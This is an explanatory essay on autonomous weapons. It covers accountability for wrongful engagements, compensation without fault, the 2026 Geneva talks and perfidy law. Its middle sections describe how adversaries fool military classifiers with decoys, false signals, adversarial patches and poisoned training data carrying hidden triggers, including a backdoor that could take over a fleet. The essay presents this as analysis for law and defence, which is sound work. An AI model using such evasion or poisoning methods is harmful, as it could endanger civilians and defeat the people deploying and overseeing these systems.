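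The comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons depends on whether we count the errors for which nobody is responsible or calculate their share of the total. Suppose soldiers make ten wrongful engagements and someone is guilty in four of them, while a weapon makes five and nobody is guilty in any. The weapon does better by Heller's test, because nobody is guilty in five of its engagements, compared with six of the soldiers'. But those five are all of the weapon's wrongful engagements, while the six are 60 percent of the soldiers'.

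Heller treats accountability mainly as a way to deter future crimes. If that is its purpose, a weapon that makes five wrongful engagements is plainly better than soldiers who make ten, unless armies grow careless because nobody is punished and the number rises. Sparrow thinks we owe it to the people we kill that someone be responsible for their deaths. Even on his view, the weapon would deny this to fewer victims. A critic who still preferred the soldiers would have to argue that it is wrong in itself to deliberately choose a weapon whose errors nobody can answer for.

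Heller's comparison also covers only criminal guilt. An army can discharge or retrain a soldier who carelessly fires at an ambulance, and his carelessness is a reason to blame him even if it isn't a war crime. An alien error may happen without anyone being careless. The gap in ordinary blame could therefore be larger for machines than the gap in criminal guilt, though nobody seems to have measured either.

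### Bo's answer to Heller

Bo rejects the idea that the existing gap justifies a new one. In her view, governments too often use the word "mistake" to hide failures in the whole targeting process. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because there are few statistics on human error and because people and machines increasingly make errors together. For example, an analyst might choose the training data, the software propose a target and a tired officer approve it.

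She warns that courts may blame whoever was closest to the accident. As airliners became more automated, pilots controlled less of the flight but still took the blame for accidents. Something similar has happened in some self-driving car crashes. A drone operator could easily become the scapegoat for decisions a software company made two years earlier.

Bo expects the law on attacks to rely less on direct intent and more on knowledge and risk. Courts would then consider whether people could foresee and understand the danger to civilians. More cases would concern failures to supervise a weapon, and programmers and weapons reviewers might become defendants. No court had tried a case of this kind when she wrote.

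Under her approach, a judge would still have to decide how to describe what the defendant needed to foresee. Bo refers to "risks of unintended harm", which suggests a general description that would cover the minibus. But a general description makes nearly every error foreseeable, so courts would also need to know how much risk is too much, which states have not agreed on.

In the part of *“Mistakes” in War* on reform, which she wrote without Khan, Hathaway argues that convicting more individuals will not reduce errors caused by faulty systems. She would put more emphasis on a state's legal duty to correct systems that repeatedly cause mistakes. This approach suits autonomous weapons well, because a state can correct a flaw in every copy of a classifier even if nobody was to blame for it.

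### Payment without proof of fault

In *War Torts* (2022), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap" (quoted in Bo). Courts can punish individuals for war crimes, and states must make amends for violations, but nobody owes anything to a civilian harmed by a lawful accident. Crootof proposes that states pay for civilian harm in war even when they acted lawfully. The families in the minibus case would then have to show that the state's drone killed their relatives, but not what the commander knew or why the classifier failed.

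States have accepted a similar rule for spacecraft. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for the damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. States also sometimes pay voluntarily. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

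This kind of rule gives the state a financial reason to reduce errors that nobody can predict individually, if the payments are large enough. Suppose closing roads to civilians would cost $2 million and prevent five deaths. If the state owes $1 million for each death, closing the roads saves it money. If it owes only $6,000, roughly what the United States paid for each person killed at Kunduz, leaving the roads open is cheaper.

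A rich state might treat payment as a fee for killing civilians, and money can't replace the punishment of someone who acted recklessly. Crootof's proposal would therefore have to work alongside criminal law. Families would also need a court or commission that could make a powerful state pay, and evidence of whose drone carried out the attack, which is hard to obtain during a war. The proposal is less suited to errors that an adversary causes on purpose, because the deployer might reasonably object to paying all the compensation.

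The proposal also covers harm by soldiers, so the families of the ambulance's passengers would have the same claim as the families of the people in the minibus. This would remove one practical disadvantage for families whose relatives were killed by a machine, although they might still want to know who was to blame.

### The November 2026 conference

In November 2026, states met in Geneva to review the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 states parties make decisions by consensus. According to Jurist, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented agreement on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers the technology. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating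 one.

The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, leaving open whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. Ziegler (2026) is less enthusiastic in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, and the ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

Existing law governs attacks like the one on the minibus, but its rules on recklessness and reasonable mistakes are unsettled. A state could make responsibility clearer without a treaty by requiring a named official to approve the expected number of wrongful engagements before each campaign. That official would have to obtain both the tester's error rate and the commander's traffic estimate, and could not later claim that nobody had known the risk.

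## How an adversary makes a weapon misidentify its target

The drone mistook the minibus for a rocket launcher by accident, but in war the enemy often has good reason to cause such errors. If a classifier fails on 1 in 10,000 of the patterns that could appear on a vehicle's roof, civilian vehicles will rarely carry one of those patterns by chance. But an adversary who can test 50,000 patterns on a copy of the model should find about five that cause an error, and can then put them where the weapon's sensors will detect them.

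An adversary can use decoys and camouflage, send false identification signals, design adversarial inputs, or tamper with the training data. These methods differ in how much access they require and in whether a person looking at the same scene would notice anything wrong.

### Decoys and camouflage

A decoy makes something worthless look like a target, and camouflage hides a real one. Neither requires access to the weapon's software, and armies used both long before weapons had software.

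*Aerei e carri armati gonfiabili comprati dalla Cina* (Martelli, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Russia is buying inflatable tanks and aircraft from China to mislead Ukrainian drones. A fake aircraft costs a few hundred dollars, and Ukraine reportedly spends thousands to hit one. Russian troops have also put mannequins in trenches, and an AI system could mistake these for soldiers, as Miller (2026) describes in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*. Other decoys are meant for human drone operators. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* reports that Russian forces place dummy launchers in plain view, near real ones that are much better hidden, so that operators will notice the dummies.

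Some camouflage seems to be aimed mainly at machines. Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* (2026) that Russian trucks have appeared in bold stripes like the "dazzle" patterns of First World War ships. A person would recognize a striped truck at once, and would probably spot it sooner than a green one. A classifier trained without images of striped trucks might miss it, because the paint creates a deliberate distribution shift. Experts told Chapple that no vivid pattern works for long, presumably because engineers can add pictures of it to the training data.

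In 2023, satellite images showed car tires laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tires on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognize a plane. A person looking at the same image still recognizes the plane. Some observers thought the tires were there to protect the aircraft from explosions. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many drones the tires, stripes or mannequins have fooled.

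### False identification signals

Some weapons identify targets by a signal they reflect or transmit, so an adversary can imitate the signal instead of the object. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed foam or wood decoy drones alongside armed Shahed drones, as Maurin (2026) explains in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*. Each decoy carries a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make it resemble a Shahed. The decoys reportedly make up about half of the drones in these attacks and cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile can cost from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

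The adversary has to know which signal the defender relies on, but doesn't need access to the defender's computers. Imitating a coded friend-or-foe reply is harder because it requires the code. A person watching a radar screen receives the same false signal as a machine and is no better protected, but someone who saw the foam drone up close would not be fooled.

Maurin, whose company develops decoys, says he has hypothesized their effect on automated classifiers but not observed it. He expects a classifier trained on confirmed examples of a decoy to learn to recognize it.

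### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an object or signal designed to make a model give a wrong output. In principle, software can start with any pattern, measure how it affects the model's scores, and keep adjusting it until the model gives the output the designer wants. The resulting pattern often looks meaningless to people.

The best-known experiment, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), produced a plastic turtle that a standard image classifier labeled a rifle. Earlier adversarial images had usually stopped working when the camera moved. The researchers solved this by optimizing the turtle's pattern for its average score across many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions, with a penalty for changing the turtle's appearance too much. They then 3D-printed the turtle in color and photographed it 100 times from different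 viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in only 2. A baseball made the same way was labeled an espresso 59 times and a baseball 10 times. The classifier had identified both objects correctly every time without the added patterns.

The researchers had picked "rifle" at random from the classifier's categories, so they could probably have chosen many others. However, they had full access to the model, and they photographed a small object at close range.

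An adversary needs the model, or a similar one, to design the pattern. Using the pattern only requires changing something the weapon will see, as Kwik (2024) points out in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*. People would often notice the pattern without guessing its purpose. The turtle still looks like a turtle, but camouflage designed to fool software tends to be conspicuous, which *VFACamou* (2026) describes as an obstacle to using it in the field. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds its patterns from a fixed set of colors so that they look more like ordinary military camouflage, but it does not claim that a uniform printed with them would hide anyone.

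### Poisoning with a hidden trigger

Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the finished model fails in a way the tamperer chose. In the most sophisticated version, the model works normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular mark on a vehicle. Kwik describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to read handwritten digits correctly unless one particular pixel in the corner was changed, which made it read any digit as an 8.

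Tampering with a weapon's training data requires some access, but perhaps less than one would expect. An adversary could post altered pictures online for a careless developer to collect, or bribe someone who labels images. Kwik notes that the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for its drone software.

A hidden trigger is very hard to notice. An engineer could test the weapon on 3,000 civilian vehicles without finding an error and still miss the trigger, because none of those vehicles carries it. In the field, a person would see only a truck with a mark on its door. There seems to be no public case of anyone poisoning a weapon this way, so the evidence so far comes from laboratories.

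### Whether printed patterns work outdoors

A pattern that works on a computer may fail on a real vehicle. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. In digital tests, the strips lowered the detector's score by 86 percent and the roof patch lowered it by 73 percent. The roof patch worked better outdoors, according to results that Woo and Lee credit to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues. From about 40 meters up, the detector's score was 20 to 34 percent of normal for cars with a roof patch and 43 or 75 percent for cars surrounded by strips. Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch does better because it moves with the car and stays in view, while small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect. Results from a drone at about 60 meters varied more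 with the car and the light.

Patterns worn by people seem to fade quickly with distance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed 30 kinds of printed patch at distances of up to 9 meters. As distance increased, the detectors' average precision, a measure of how well they find people without false alarms, recovered from 60 to 85 percent. The patches also worked less well in bright light and when seen from the side. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report high success rates, but they tested only within 1.5 meters of the camera and 30 degrees of straight ahead. The "real-world" tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale toy cars. Few of these results apply to a soldier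 on foot under a drone 100 meters up.

Bad weather weakens both the pattern and the detector. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested a roof patch on aerial pictures of a street, using a detector that normally reports a car if its score is at least 0.50. In clear pictures, the patch lowered the average score from 0.83 to 0.14. In simulated rain, snow, fog and changes in light, the average was 0.63 without the patch and 0.23 with it. The patch lowered the score by less in bad weather, but the average was still below the detector's threshold. Real rain on a printed sheet is harder to study than simulated weather, because the sheet may wrinkle, shine or collect mud.

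### How well defenses hold

Wang, Lau and colleagues trained a more resistant detector by blacking out the background in many training pictures, to make it rely less on the background, and pasting random patches on the cars, to train it to detect cars with something on the roof. When they put printed patches on real cars, the original detector's average score fell to 0.01. A detector with ordinary training on pictures of the same street scored 0.38, and the resistant one scored 0.75.

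A defense also has to work against an adversary who knows about it. The new detector scored 0.62 against digital patches designed to defeat the model being tested, while the other defenses scored between 0.14 and 0.30. But when the researchers tried other ways of designing the patch, the most effective one lowered the new detector's score to 0.48, just under the usual threshold. This is real progress, though the test was small, with 63 pictures from one street. The defense also depends on guessing where the patch will be.

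Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defenses, most of which try to find a patch in the image and erase it. Across 11 detectors, patches designed to hide people reduced average precision to about 31 percent, and the best defense raised it to 77 percent. Many of the defenses did much worse when the attacker designed a patch to evade them. One defense, PAD, still worked well against such patches, but it took about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a weapon in flight. In outdoor tests, it also tended to mistake people for patches, so a weapon using it might erase civilians near its target from the image and fail to detect them.

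Natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, were much less effective than the garish ones, but the defenses did little to counter them. An adversary who wants to avoid both human attention and software filters therefore has to use a less reliable patch.

### Three aims of deception

The first aim is to make the weapon hold fire. Most patch experiments test this aim, and it is usually the easiest to achieve because any label other than "tank" will protect the tank. An adversary can also make protected people seem to be present, for example by getting soldiers classified as Red Cross staff, which raises a separate question about perfidy. Hiding tanks can indirectly harm civilians, because a commander whose drones keep missing tanks may lower the score threshold for attacking, and the drones will then attack more civilian trucks by mistake.

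The adversary's second aim is to make the weapon attack its own side. To do this, the adversary has to make the classifier mistake a friendly tank for an enemy one, but can't easily reach a friendly tank to attach a patch. Kwik thinks that more specific errors are harder to cause, and that an especially demanding deception might require a hidden trigger.

The third aim is to turn the weapon on civilians. Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) describes a hypothetical occupied town where a vendor hands out turtle figurines at the market. The occupier's automatic guns misidentify the turtles as rifles and kill dozens of people on their way home. Public outrage then forces the occupier to withdraw all the guns, as its enemy intended. Handing out objects with a deceptive pattern is much easier than attaching such a pattern to an enemy tank, so civilians may be more exposed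 to this kind of deception than soldiers are.

Some adversaries may not care what the weapon hits, as long as it isn't their own forces. Kwik recounts that during the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighborhoods by mistake. Britain presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from their intended targets. A mannequin beside a farmhouse could likewise draw an attack onto the family inside, whether or not the soldiers who put it there intended that.

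How a weapon combines successive images affects whether it is easier to hide a target from it or to make it attack the wrong one. Suppose it takes 20 pictures of each vehicle, and errors in them are independent. A patch that hides a tank in 90 percent of pictures will hide it in all 20 about 12 percent of the time. A pattern that makes a civilian car look like a tank in 10 percent of pictures will succeed at least once about 88 percent of the time. A weapon that attacked after a single detection would therefore usually attack both the tank and the car. Requiring many detections in a row would protect the car but make the tank easier to hide. Successive pictures from a real drone are similar, so these effects would be smaller, but the designer still has to choose which deception to guard against.

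### Why one deception can work on many weapons

An adversary who can't get hold of a weapon's model may be able to develop a deception on another model. A deception designed against one model often works on others, a property called transferability, because models trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar cues. Yan and colleagues designed patches against each of eight detectors and tested them on all the others. In every combination, the detector scored below 45 on a scale where 100 is its performance without patches.

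An attack transfers less reliably between models that differ more. Wang, Lau and colleagues took a patch designed against a large detector and tried it on a very small one, sized for a drone. The small detector's score fell only from 0.66 to 0.55.

Commercial products have proved harder to fool than laboratory models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues used published methods to try to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four car models sold by leading brands. Only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method worked, although the original papers had reported an average success rate of 52 percent. One likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory, so the method has to work at every moment as the car approaches. But against certain functions the deception worked every time, and an adversary can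 look for the one method that works.

When weapons are identical, an attack doesn't have to transfer between different models. If a captured computer, like the unencrypted one from Zaporizhzhia, contains the classifier in readable form, the adversary's engineers can test patterns on it for weeks. A pattern that works on that copy should work about equally well on every drone with the same version. Poisoning can affect even more weapons. Kwik warns that if all of a deployer's weapons use the same compromised base model, a hidden trigger could briefly give the adversary control of the entire fleet.

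### Whether soldiers are harder to deceive

Soldiers fall for deceptions too. In January 2025, Maurin was in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk and didn't know whether Russian troops had taken a certain trench. He knew the Russians were listening to the radio, so he made a fake call, pretending to be in the trench and asking for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers, apparently with a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to search the trench. The Russians were right to check a surprising report, but doing so revealed that they held the position.

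Still, a soldier's ability to check a target is usually an advantage. If a tank hasn't moved in three days, she can wait to see whether anyone gets in or ask a drone pilot to look for tracks. If she learns it is made of rubber, she can tell the next patrol. A standard classifier gives the same view of the rubber tank the same high score every time, and a drone that explodes on it doesn't send a warning to the next one. Kwik makes a similar point about poisoning. If an instructor taught soldiers always to rush to the middle of any room with a red carpet, they would ask why, but a model simply learns the pattern.

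Engineers can program a weapon to do some of these things, such as comparing a camera image with a heat image before attacking. An inflatable tank with no warm engine might then fool a tired soldier with binoculars but not the weapon.

Suspicion can also be dangerous for civilians. Soldiers who have lost friends to a bomber dressed as a farmer may start to treat every farmer as a threat. A classifier won't make this change on its own, although its owners might respond to a deception by lowering its threshold for identifying someone as a threat.

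Machines' greatest disadvantage is that an adversary can test tricks on them in advance. An army that captures a weapon's classifier can make a thousand copies of it, try 50,000 tricks on them and expect one that works to fool the other weapons that use the same classifier. It can find a pattern that no soldier would think to look for and keep using it until the deployer notices the failures and works out their cause. The army can question a captured soldier, but it can't run these tests on him, so it has to guess what will deceive his comrades. They may recognize the trick because they can also guess what the army might try.

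## When deceiving a classifier counts as perfidy

The law of war permits most of the tricks that might fool an autonomous weapon. Inflatable tanks, tires on a bomber's wings and foam decoy drones are ruses, or lawful deceptions. A deception becomes perfidy if someone uses it to kill, injure or capture an enemy by falsely inviting trust in a protection that the law of war grants. Lawyers disagree about whether deceiving only software can be perfidy.

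### The elements of perfidy

The rule is in Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, where "adversary" means the deceived side, which here is the weapon's deployer. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war* divides the rule into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The deception concerns a protection that the law of war itself grants, such as the protection of medics or of soldiers who surrender.
2. It invites the enemy to be confident that he has this protection or must give it to someone else.
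3. The deceiver intends to betray that confidence.
4. An enemy dies or suffers injury as a result (or, on a broader view, capture).

A soldier who pretends to surrender, waits for his enemies to leave their trench and then shoots them meets all four conditions. Article 37 also gives pretending to be wounded or a civilian as examples. A rubber tank fails the first condition, because the law doesn't protect tanks from attack. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) describes how generative AI could feed false data to an enemy's tracking algorithms. That is a ruse if the data only hides a unit's location, but it could be perfidy if the data makes the unit look like a field hospital and the unit then attacks.

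Destroying property doesn't meet the fourth condition. Using a fake ambulance to get close to an unmanned gun and blow it up isn't perfidy if nobody is hurt. The rule will therefore cover fewer deceptions as machines replace soldiers at the front. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (Corn, 2023) argues that requiring harm already makes the rule too weak a deterrent, and that attempts should be unlawful too.

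Article 38 fills part of this gap by prohibiting misuse of the red cross, the flag of truce and the signals reserved for medical transport, even if the misuse harms nobody. *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (Price, 2020) gives the example of an army that sends a few soldiers under a flag of truce just to delay the enemy. This doesn't violate the rule against perfidy, because nobody is hurt, but it is still unlawful.

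### States outside the treaty

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Customary law still prohibits all six states from killing or injuring by perfidy. The ICRC thinks custom also prohibits capturing people this way, but the US Defense Department's manual suggests it may not.

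The older Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Watts (2014) argues in *Law-of-War Perfidy* that later treaties turned this broad idea of betrayed trust into a narrow technical term. The Hague wording doesn't mention anyone's beliefs, so a lawyer could argue that it covers deceiving a machine. Price replies that "treacherously" is too vague to settle the question, and that states have not used such deceptions often enough for custom to clarify the term.

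### The narrow reading

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I covers acts that invite an adversary's "confidence" and lead him "to believe" that protection applies. A classifier that gives a vehicle a score of 0.95 for "ambulance" doesn't believe anything, so on a narrow reading of the article, deceiving the classifier can be perfidy only if the deception also fools a person.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts disagreed about whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy. They considered malware that poses as a manufacturer's update and makes an enemy official's pacemaker fail. Most thought this would be perfidy. The others thought it would not, because the confidence that perfidy betrays "presupposes human involvement".

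Price, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, defends the minority view. He relies on the rule's purpose as well as its wording. The purpose is to preserve enough trust between enemies for them to negotiate, accept surrenders and spare protected people, and he thinks that deceiving a machine doesn't damage this trust. He also points out that an army may not fight in its enemy's uniforms but may use its enemy's passwords, because every army is expected to guard its own passwords. In his view, armies should guard their software in the same way.

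Price admits that his reading can produce arbitrary results. If the pacemaker's owner had to approve the update on his phone, the same malware would be perfidy, because it would have deceived a human. Price accepts this because he thinks the deception is the wrong, not the death of someone the enemy could lawfully kill anyway.

Kwik also preferred the narrow reading in 2024, arguing that machines only execute their programming. In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025), Velenczei concluded that, under current understandings, it is barely possible, if at all, to deceive an autonomous system in the sense that Article 37 requires.

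### The functional reading and the convoy

Both have since changed their position. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei argue that, for the purposes of perfidy, a machine relies on a signal when the signal makes it hold fire as the law requires.

In one hypothetical case, a convoy moves along a contested road at dusk. Its vehicles transmit humanitarian identification codes, move as an evacuation convoy would and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. A surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical and recommends holding fire, and the system that controls the weapons accepts the recommendation. Minutes later, before any human has looked at the convoy, its uncrewed vehicles release armed drones that kill some of the defenders.

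Three of the four conditions clearly hold. The law protects medical vehicles, the people who designed the convoy meant to exploit that protection, and defenders died. It doesn't matter that the dead had never heard of the convoy. The Tallinn experts thought the person deceived need not be the victim, as when an army emails a false offer of surrender and ambushes the unit sent to accept it.

The remaining condition is confidence. White and colleagues argue that the rule exists to keep signals of protection reliable, and that this purpose is the same whether a soldier or a machine acting for soldiers receives them. One can also find human confidence in this case. A commander who sets her weapons to spare vehicles with medical codes is trusting that enemies will not abuse the codes, even if she never thinks about this convoy. Price could reply that the convoy didn't lead her to believe anything,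 since she trusted the codes before it appeared.

The convoy is probably unlawful even on the narrow reading, if its codes are among the signals the protocol reserves for medical transport. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese argue that misusing such a signal violates Article 38 whether it deceives a human, a machine or nobody. But lawyers disagree about whether some digital identifiers count, such as an internet address registered to an aid agency.

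The choice between the readings matters more when a protection has no official sign. Suppose an autonomous gun guards a camp and holds fire when someone raises his hands. An enemy soldier raises his hands, walks past the gun and shoots the soldiers sleeping behind it. He has used no emblem, and no human saw the gesture. On the narrow reading this isn't perfidy, even though feigning surrender to kill is the standard example of perfidy. That result is hard to accept, which is a good reason to prefer the functional reading.

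Criminal courts might still have to read the rule narrowly. Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(xi) Treacherously killing or wounding* reproduces the International Criminal Court's elements for treacherous killing, which require that the accused invited the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(e)(ix) Treacherously killing or wounding* shows that, in civil wars, the people killed or injured must also be the people whose confidence the accused invited. The court's statute requires judges to resolve ambiguities in favor of the accused. A state that sent the convoy could therefore violate Article 37 without anyone being guilty of this crime.

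### A pattern that means nothing to people

Suppose that instead of humanitarian codes, the convoy transmits a signal that sounds like random noise to any human listener but makes the enemy's software classify the vehicles as a medical convoy. No treaty reserves this noise for medical use, so Article 38, as written, doesn't prohibit it. On the narrow reading, the trick is an ordinary ruse.

White and colleagues think it is perfidy if the designers deliberately made the system treat the convoy as protected and then exploited this, because the effect is like that of a false emblem. The argument from the commander's trust is weaker here, because she trusted medical codes and perhaps her classifier, but neither she nor anyone else trusted the noise.

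The designers' intent can be hard to establish. Suppose a painted pattern changes a classifier's scores for a tank as follows:

| Category | Score without the pattern | Score with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Civilian truck | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Ambulance | 0.02 | 0.81 |

One designer might have used software to find a pattern that raises a tank's score for "ambulance". Another might have tried only to lower its score for "tank", and got "ambulance" by chance. Kwik distinguished these cases in 2024 and noted that intent to abuse the law is easier to show in the first. He also pointed out that an adversary often can't see which label the enemy's system produces. Both designers could paint the same pattern on their tanks, so an investigator would need their files to tell whether they meant to abuse an ambulance's legal protection or only to camouflage the tank.

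A state could also claim that its software had discovered the trick by itself. Kwik and Wiese describe a program that learns by trial and error to protect a military network. If attackers tend to leave the ICRC's systems alone, the program might learn to impersonate those systems without anyone planning it. The impersonation would still violate Article 38, which requires no intent, but it would not be perfidy in the usual sense.

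The functional reading also risks prohibiting ordinary camouflage. Suppose a classifier has only two categories, "military" and "civilian". Any paint that hides a tank from it will make it label the tank "civilian", a protected status. If the crew then fires and kills someone, the names the enemy's engineers chose for the categories shouldn't determine whether the crew killed by feigning civilian status or was just well hidden. Price raises a similar problem about malware. A soldier may blend into a city street but may not pose as a civilian walking along it, and Price argues that for software there is often no difference between the two.

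Most camouflage would not count as perfidy if the law required proof that the designers wanted the weapon to detect something protected, rather than to miss the tank. This requirement wouldn't help with the two-category classifier if the designers had captured a copy and knew its categories, because making it miss the tank would then mean making it label the tank civilian. White and colleagues acknowledge that ruses, electronic warfare and perfidy may be hard to distinguish.

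Price would instead extend the ban on misusing emblems to images meant to look like an emblem to a machine. This would cover a sticker that a weapon classifies as a red cross but people can't see. It wouldn't cover a pattern that makes soldiers look wounded, because the wounded have no emblem.

### The compliance paradox

The more reliably a weapon spares whatever carries a protected sign, the more an adversary can gain by faking the sign, which White and colleagues call a compliance paradox. A fake ambulance would not work against a weapon that gave ambulances no protection. Machines don't pity a wounded enemy, so some tricks that work on people might fail on them. But if a weapon applies a rule the same way every time, an adversary can test the rule and learn how to trigger it.

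If a weapon can't distinguish real signals from false ones, the deployer can protect its soldiers only by endangering the people the signals are meant to protect. Suppose 50 real ambulances and 10 fake ones transmit the same code. If the weapon spares every vehicle that transmits the code, all 10 fakes get through. If the deployer sets the weapon to ignore the code 40 percent of the time, the weapon will stop about four fakes and attack about 20 real ambulances.

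Attacking the real ambulances would still be unlawful, but a commander who has lost soldiers to fake ones will be under pressure to stop trusting the code. Price concedes that armies might respond to such tricks by relaxing their weapons' standards for distinguishing civilians from combatants, or by giving up weapons that distinguish them better than people do. Soldiers also stop trusting white flags after a false surrender, but a software update could make a whole fleet of weapons ignore them overnight.

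Ambulances and hospitals might be able to prove their identity with a digital emblem that the ICRC is developing, which includes a certificate that computers can check. A NATO-accredited center has tested the emblem in an exercise, and Kwik and Wiese think software is very unlikely to fake it. The law also protects people who are wounded or surrendering, but they have no such certificate, and a drone can recognize them only by how they look and move. If armies stop trusting those cues, these people will have no other way to show that they are protected.

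Treating the exploit as perfidy would help only if it deterred people from using it. An adversary willing to fake an ambulance may not care whether doing so is unlawful, and one who uses a meaningless pattern may expect that nobody can prove intent. Some faking would also remain lawful because it harms nobody, as when a healthy soldier lies still so that a drone takes him for a casualty, and then crawls away. If many soldiers do this, drones that spare motionless people will also spare many lawful targets, and their owners will be tempted to turn that restriction off.

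### Making civilians look like targets

An adversary can also do the opposite, as in the example of the vendor whose turtle figurines make automatic guns fire on townspeople. This may be the worst deception of all, but it isn't perfidy on either reading. Perfidy invites the enemy to grant or expect protection, while the figurines make a weapon fire on people who are already protected. The victims are also civilians, not members of the opposing force.

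CCDCOE's *Cyber deception during armed conflict* shows how strictly these conditions apply. In one of its hypothetical cases, a state hacks a Red Cross app and tells civilians they can collect aid beside a bridge. The crowd blocks enemy reinforcements, and soldiers on the far side die. CCDCOE concludes that this isn't perfidy, because the state betrayed the confidence of civilians rather than of its adversary, though it probably misused the Red Cross name. In another case, a state swaps the markers for friendly and enemy forces on its adversary's tracking system, so that pilots call off an attack. This isn't perfidy either, because the law of war doesn't protect soldiers from their own side's fire.

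Other rules in Additional Protocol I may prohibit making civilians look like targets:

| Rule | How it might apply | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians must not be the object of attack (Article 51(2)) | The adversary uses the deployer's gun to shoot civilians | Handing out a figurine isn't a violent act |
| Attacks must not be indiscriminate (Article 51(4)) | The pattern makes the gun fire at soldiers and civilians alike | The same |
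| Parties must not use civilians to shield military operations (Article 51(7)) | The gun fires at shoppers instead of the adversary's soldiers | The usual case is placing soldiers or weapons among civilians |
| Parties must direct operations only against military objectives and take constant care to spare civilians (Articles 48 and 57(1)) | These duties apply even to operations that aren't attacks | It is unclear how much care they require |

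The first two rules apply only if the deception is itself an attack, which the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Cyber operations have led many lawyers to consider an act's effects, because writing code, like placing a figurine, isn't violent in itself but can kill. Kwik argues that a deception is an attack if the deceiver intends it to make the weapon kill or injure people, or can foresee that it will. On that view, the vendor who wants the guns to fire on the townspeople is attacking civilians, which is a war crime. A soldier who puts a mannequin beside a farmhouse only to make a drone waste its warhead may also be carrying out an attack if he knows that a family lives there.

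## Who is responsible when an adversary tricks a weapon into killing civilians

If handing out a deceptive pattern counts as an attack, the adversary who does it must take as much care to spare civilians as someone who opens fire. Otherwise, most of that duty stays with the deployer, whose weapon does the shooting. In unclear cases, each side could call the other the attacker, and neither might check whether civilians are in danger. Kwik proposes to settle such cases by asking what harm the adversary could foresee.

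### Kwik's model

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether offensive or defensive. Anyone who launches an attack must follow the rules on precautions and proportionality. In other military operations, an army must still take constant care to spare civilians and protect those under its control from the effects of the fighting, but it doesn't have to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military advantage.

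The Tallinn Manual treats a cyber operation as an attack if it will foreseeably kill or injure people or damage objects. The word "foreseeably" keeps people from becoming attackers through consequences they had no way to expect. Kwik applies the same test to deceptions, which he sorts by what the adversary wants:

| Kwik's name for the strategy | What the adversary wants the weapon to do | Is the deception an attack? |
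|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | Fire on the deployer's own forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | Fire on civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | Fire at anything except the adversary's forces | If the adversary can reasonably foresee harm |
| False negative | Overlook the adversary's forces | Usually not |
| Random drop | Make more mistakes of any kind | If the adversary can reasonably foresee harm |

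Turning a weapon on soldiers or civilians is always an attack, because violence is the purpose. An adversary who makes a gun fire on its owner's troops in a busy street must therefore estimate, as an artillery officer would, how many passersby will die and, if possible, wait for the street to empty. Hiding soldiers from a weapon usually makes it less violent, so Kwik would not normally call it an attack, though he notes that some lawyers might if it seriously weakened the deployer's forces.

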